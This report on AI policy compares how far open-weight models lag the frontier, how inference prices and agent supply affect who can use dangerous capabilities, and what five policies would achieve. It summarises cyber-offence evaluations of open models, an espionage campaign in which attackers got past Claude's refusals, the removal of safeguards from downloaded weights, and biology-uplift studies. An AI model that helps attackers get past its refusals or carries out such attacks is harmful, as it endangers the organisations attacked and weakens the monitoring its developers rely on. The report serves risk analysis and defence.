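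On one index, open-source models' lag behind the frontier had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated that trend to zero, partly as a joke, to get the date in the title. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. On the predicted date, Raschka measured a lag of three months.

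The lag between closed and open-weight models on hacking tests is more relevant to the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a newer example, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks built for practising attacks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

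| Test | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Average of 18 benchmarks, to June 2026 | Just under 5 months | Dborin |
| Length of task a model can do | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AI Security Institute |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The October figure comes from an Epoch AI comparison that Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise in *The Epoch Brief*. Some of the scores in that comparison are based on only a few tests.

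Leaked questions could make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models* estimates the lag across 17 benchmarks at roughly 4 to 6 months on public questions and 8 to 10 months on secret ones. This is less of a concern for the institute's results on its newly built networks, since developers could not have trained on them.

A steady lag of about five months is consistent with the growing delay in the Meek Models calculation, because that calculation assumes a fixed budget and open-weight developers' budgets are not fixed. If their spending grows as fast as the leaders' and both groups improve 14-fold a year, a five-month lag means they spend about a third as much as the leaders. The lag would grow if their spending grew more slowly than the leaders' or if they stopped publishing their best models.

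Price adds to the wait only when a task is expensive. If a task costs a few dollars, almost anyone can pay for it as soon as an unrestricted model can do it, so the wait is just the lag of about five months. A comment on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* similarly argues that today's tasks cost so little that, if any were catastrophically risky, the cost of computation would hardly matter. But if prices fell fivefold a year, a $50,000 job would still cost about $26,000 after five months, and someone with $500 would have to wait another two and a half years.

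### Models that run at home

The largest models are expensive to run even when their parameters are public, because they need several expensive chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open-weight models that fit on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. A copy of the underlying study on the Longterm Wiki puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that then cost less than $2,500. According to the study, the lag in real use may be longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

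Newer data measure the gap in index points, which do not convert neatly into months. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best model overall, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

Long tasks are hard to run at home because graphics cards have limited memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB, and a 40-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter takes up 20 GB, leaving 12 GB for the KV cache. If the cache uses as much memory per token as in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, 12 GB holds about 73,000 tokens, fewer than the 88,000 in the median request from SemiAnalysis' programming agents. A more compact cache would allow longer contexts, but a home card is still better suited to short questions than to an agent that works for hours.

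The memory shortage of 2026 also made home hardware more expensive, since graphics cards need memory. People who already own a suitable card are unaffected. Running a 575-watt card day and night costs them about $2.50 a day at average American household electricity prices, however many tokens it produces.

### Who gets the newest agents

Price also decides how many agents a person can run at once. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's chips could support. High-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production, so the paper uses projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate the supply of Nvidia GB300 chips or equivalents, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The result is an upper limit, because delays in building data centres could leave some chips idle.

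Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* a range of about 30 to 170 million agents for the most capable models. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. The table divides each number equally among eight billion people.

| Model | Agents running at once | Agent time per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable, low estimate | 30 million | 5 minutes |
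| Most capable, high estimate | 170 million | 31 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 5.7 hours |

Companies will sell agents to whoever pays most rather than divide them equally. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing went to paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. One agent would cost between about $9 and $100 an hour, depending on which ends of the two ranges go together. Someone with $500 could hire one of the most capable agents for between 5 hours and a little over two days. Running a hundred of them for a week would cost at least $145,000.

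These prices could fall quickly if demand disappoints, which Li and Bye regard as the main uncertainty. At current prices, an attacker with little money can use one of the newest agents briefly but cannot run a large team of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs 1/63 to 1/11 as much hardware per agent. It is one of the open-weight models that the AI Security Institute found to be four to seven months behind on hacking. An attacker who accepts that lag can run many more agents for the same money.

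## What limits the spread of dangerous capabilities besides price

A person who can afford a dangerous capability may still be unable to get or use it. Developers keep some of the strongest models from the public, and providers refuse some requests. Many harmful acts also require skills and materials that no model supplies. Cheaper tokens do little to remove most of these barriers.

For some kinds of hacking, price is already a minor obstacle. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost $800 at $8 per million, the current input rate for the top American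 models. If nearly all of the tokens got the discount for repeated text, they would cost about $80. Output tokens would add to both figures.

### Access to the strongest models

The same tests show how much capability an attacker loses by using an open-weight model. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models on that test.

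| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading American models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached, out of 32, in the simulated network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the network | Not given | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best |

On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so 20 times on average. UK AISI and CAISI still conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network used for testing was easier to attack than a real one, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

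Developers can also restrict a closed model to chosen customers. Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders and makers of critical software, and sold Claude Fable 5 to the public. Governments have intervened too. Three days after Fable 5 came out in June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July.

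### Refusals and account checks

The company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. The British and American testers switched off these safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than the table suggests. They left Kimi K3's safeguards on, but it still attempted attacks. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot cut them off by closing an account.

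Safeguards on closed models also fail. In 2025, Anthropic uncovered an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude for 80–90% of the work, including finding security flaws and stealing passwords. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tried to enter about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few. The attackers got past Claude's refusals, but Anthropic detected the operation through monitoring and banned the accounts. A state-backed group could have paid far more for tokens, so lower prices would have made little difference to it.

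Anthropic (2026) later reviewed the misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reported that all but one case involved models weaker than its Fable and Mythos class. This could mean that restrictions and stronger safeguards work, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two of those nine months, and the review covers only misuse that Anthropic noticed. The cases also suggest that attackers find cheaper models good enough for much of what they do. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports growing concern among researchers about such models.

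### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that plans to publish a model can try to keep it from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, by removing cyberattack material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of attacking real software flaws.

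| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the 57-point gain in score from the new training. Finding and exploiting flaws takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing code, so a developer probably can't remove most of a model's ability to exploit flaws without damaging its ability to repair them.

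Moonshot's method may also have left in place what K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, and leaving material out of the later training does not erase the effects of the earlier training. A developer that filtered the text from the start might do better. Even then, someone with the weights, some skill and enough computing power could train the missing material back in, and the cost of doing so falls along with other AI costs.

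The results come from one company's test, so they are a rough guide, but they are consistent with the AI Security Institute's finding that K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on simulated networks.

### Skill, equipment and materials

A hacker can do nearly everything on a computer, but making a biological weapon would require physical work. Two controlled studies published in February 2026 show how much that physical work matters by comparing novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet.

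*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared people with and without AI on biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with a science background and some programming experience worked on longer problems. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

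In the other study, run in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on tasks that represent part of the process of building a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found no benefit on the main measure: 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Only nine people completed them in total, so the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. AI did seem to help people start tasks and get further through them. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a gap slightly too small to rule out chance.

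Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which suggests that they lacked the kind of practical skill people learn by watching. Price did not hold them back. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones might teach better.

The physical work needed for a harmful act sets a minimum cost for it, just as the price of coal does for coal power. Suppose the AI help for some act cost $50,000 and the laboratory, materials and staff cost $100,000. Free AI would then reduce the total by only a third. This protection would weaken if laboratories that run experiments for remote customers became common and did not check their requests.

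### Whether cyberattacks have increased

Cyberattacks have fewer physical barriers, so cheaper and better models should affect them first. The evidence of harm is mixed so far. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared Epoch AI's June and September 2026 polls and found no detectable rise in the share of American adults affected by cyber incidents since Fable 5 launched.

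The polls could easily miss a moderate increase in incidents. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes an October survey in the same series with 2,015 adults. If about 10% of people in each of two such surveys reported an incident, the margin of error on the change would be nearly two percentage points. A rise from 10% to 11% would mean more than two million extra victims but would be too small to detect. A survey of individuals also provides little information about attacks on companies and governments.

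Evidence for a sharp rise is weaker still. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats a social media post about an estimate by the firm Rand Group that yearly incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000. The post doesn't define an incident, and the count must be narrow, because Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covered more than 31,000 incidents. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, think the public is ignoring the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity. Their list of recent events includes several serious breaches, but also failures with other causes, such as a halt to American flights after a router upgrade.

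Software flaws have overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for 31% of breaches compared with 13% for passwords, according to Verizon data reported by Clyde & Co. AI that finds flaws cheaply could push that share higher, but other causes could also explain the shift.

### When cheap inference helps attackers and when it helps defenders

Defenders can buy the same tokens as attackers at the same prices. Once an attacker with little money can afford to search a program for flaws, a small company can afford to check its own software too.

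Cheap searching for software flaws helps defenders most when they can search first and fix everything they find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each one that remains. If the maker removes 90 before release, the attacker will almost certainly find at least one of the other ten, but if the maker removes 99, the attacker fails half the time. Removing the last few flaws therefore improves safety most, and lower prices let a maker keep searching for them. The maker pays for each fix only once, and it protects every user.

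Cheap searching for software flaws helps attackers when fixes are slow to reach users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. If they need 30 days to turn that information into an attack and a company takes 40 days to install the fix, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 39 days. If AI also helps the company install the fix in five days, it is exposed for only four. But hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they can't update that quickly, and some of it can't be updated at all.

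Defenders appear to be using their early access. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Money explains some of the increase. Anthropic's programme for defenders provided up to $100 million of free use, according to a jc-aiwiki summary of *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026). The count also doesn't show how many users have installed the fixes, and a flaw remains dangerous until they do.

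Security experts disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three of them say AI is finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them. *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave this warning in August, though some of them also sell tools for defence. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) think familiar security measures can largely contain the threat. Both groups could be right about different targets, since a large software company can apply those measures quickly and a small hospital often can't.

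In biology, defenders gain less from cheap tokens. AI may speed up the design of a vaccine, but testing and manufacturing it still take months, and the attacker chooses when to start.

### Policies under three price paths

The table compares five policies under three paths for the cost of a dangerous job, which starts at $50,000 when a model can first do it. The cost falls 13-fold a year on the fast path and threefold a year on the slow one. On the third path, the early floor, progress stops while the job still costs $1,000, and the table shows the situation after that point. The fast path also assumes that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls 2.8-fold a year, and that software makes each chip 3.2 times as productive each year. On the slow path, the computation falls 1.5-fold a year and each chip becomes twice as productive.

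| Policy | Fast fall | Slow fall | Early floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold | A model that needed 10 times the threshold slips under it in 2.2 years | Slips under it in 5.7 years | A model still above the threshold stays there |
| Chip export controls | The same chips do 33 times as much work after three years | 8 times as much | No more work than before |
| Cloud customer checks above $10,000 of use | The job escapes the check in about 8 months | About 18 months | A check set below $1,000 always covers the job |
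| Delayed release of weights | Price alone keeps out a $500 buyer for 1.8 years | For 4.2 years | Permanently |
| Strengthening defences | A developer with $10 million is 3.6 years ahead of a person with $1,000 | 8.4 years ahead | The lead is permanent for anyone who can't pay $1,000 |

Training-compute thresholds place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and a California law uses 10^26. These thresholds are attractive because a developer knows the amount of computation before training begins. But as methods improve, developers can train equally dangerous models with less computation than any fixed threshold, and if regulators keep lowering the threshold, it will cover many harmless models too. Moonshot claims that the design of its Kimi K3 model gets 2.5 times as much intelligence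 from the same computation (The Decoder, 2026). If that is right, Kimi K3 shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. The amount of computation also does not show what a developer trained the model to do.

Chip export controls have strong support in the US government, which wants to slow China's AI development. They can limit how many agents a country runs and how fast its companies train new models, and they would matter most if software stopped improving. They do little against an individual attacker, who needs few chips. Critics often complain that the affected companies become more efficient because chips are scarce. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, who said the lack of computing "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", and everyone who downloads the company's models benefits from that work.

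Smuggling weakens the controls further. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to *The Epoch Brief*. At the reported price of $80,000 to $150,000 each, the gap equals 21,000 to 40,000 servers. The figures are consistent with smuggling but don't prove it. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that China has meanwhile proposed export controls on AI hacking tools themselves.

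Customer checks would require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule for foreign customers in 2024. These checks suit large jobs, such as training a model or running thousands of agents, and become less useful as dangerous jobs shrink to the size of ordinary ones. Covering smaller jobs would mean collecting information on millions of harmless customers, and an attacker could still use a foreign provider or a home computer.

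Delaying the release of weights matters most for cheap jobs, since price already keeps most people away from expensive ones. A delay therefore becomes more valuable as prices fall. Moonshot partly accepts the idea and says it does not want to publish weights that advance the frontier of hacking ability. But a delay achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model, and DeepSeek's open model scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Moonshot also argues that open weights help more organisations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention, and a delay would postpone that help.

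Using the lead time to strengthen defences is the only one of the five policies that doesn't depend on keeping a capability scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes to fix important software before attackers get similar models. Pilz, Heim and Brown also recommend that governments prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. A fast fall in prices leaves less time for this work but makes each search for flaws cheaper. For cheap attacks, defenders have only the few months before an open-weight model catches up. Finding flaws is now easier than getting people to install the fixes, so the money may do more good if some of it goes to updating or replacing old systems.
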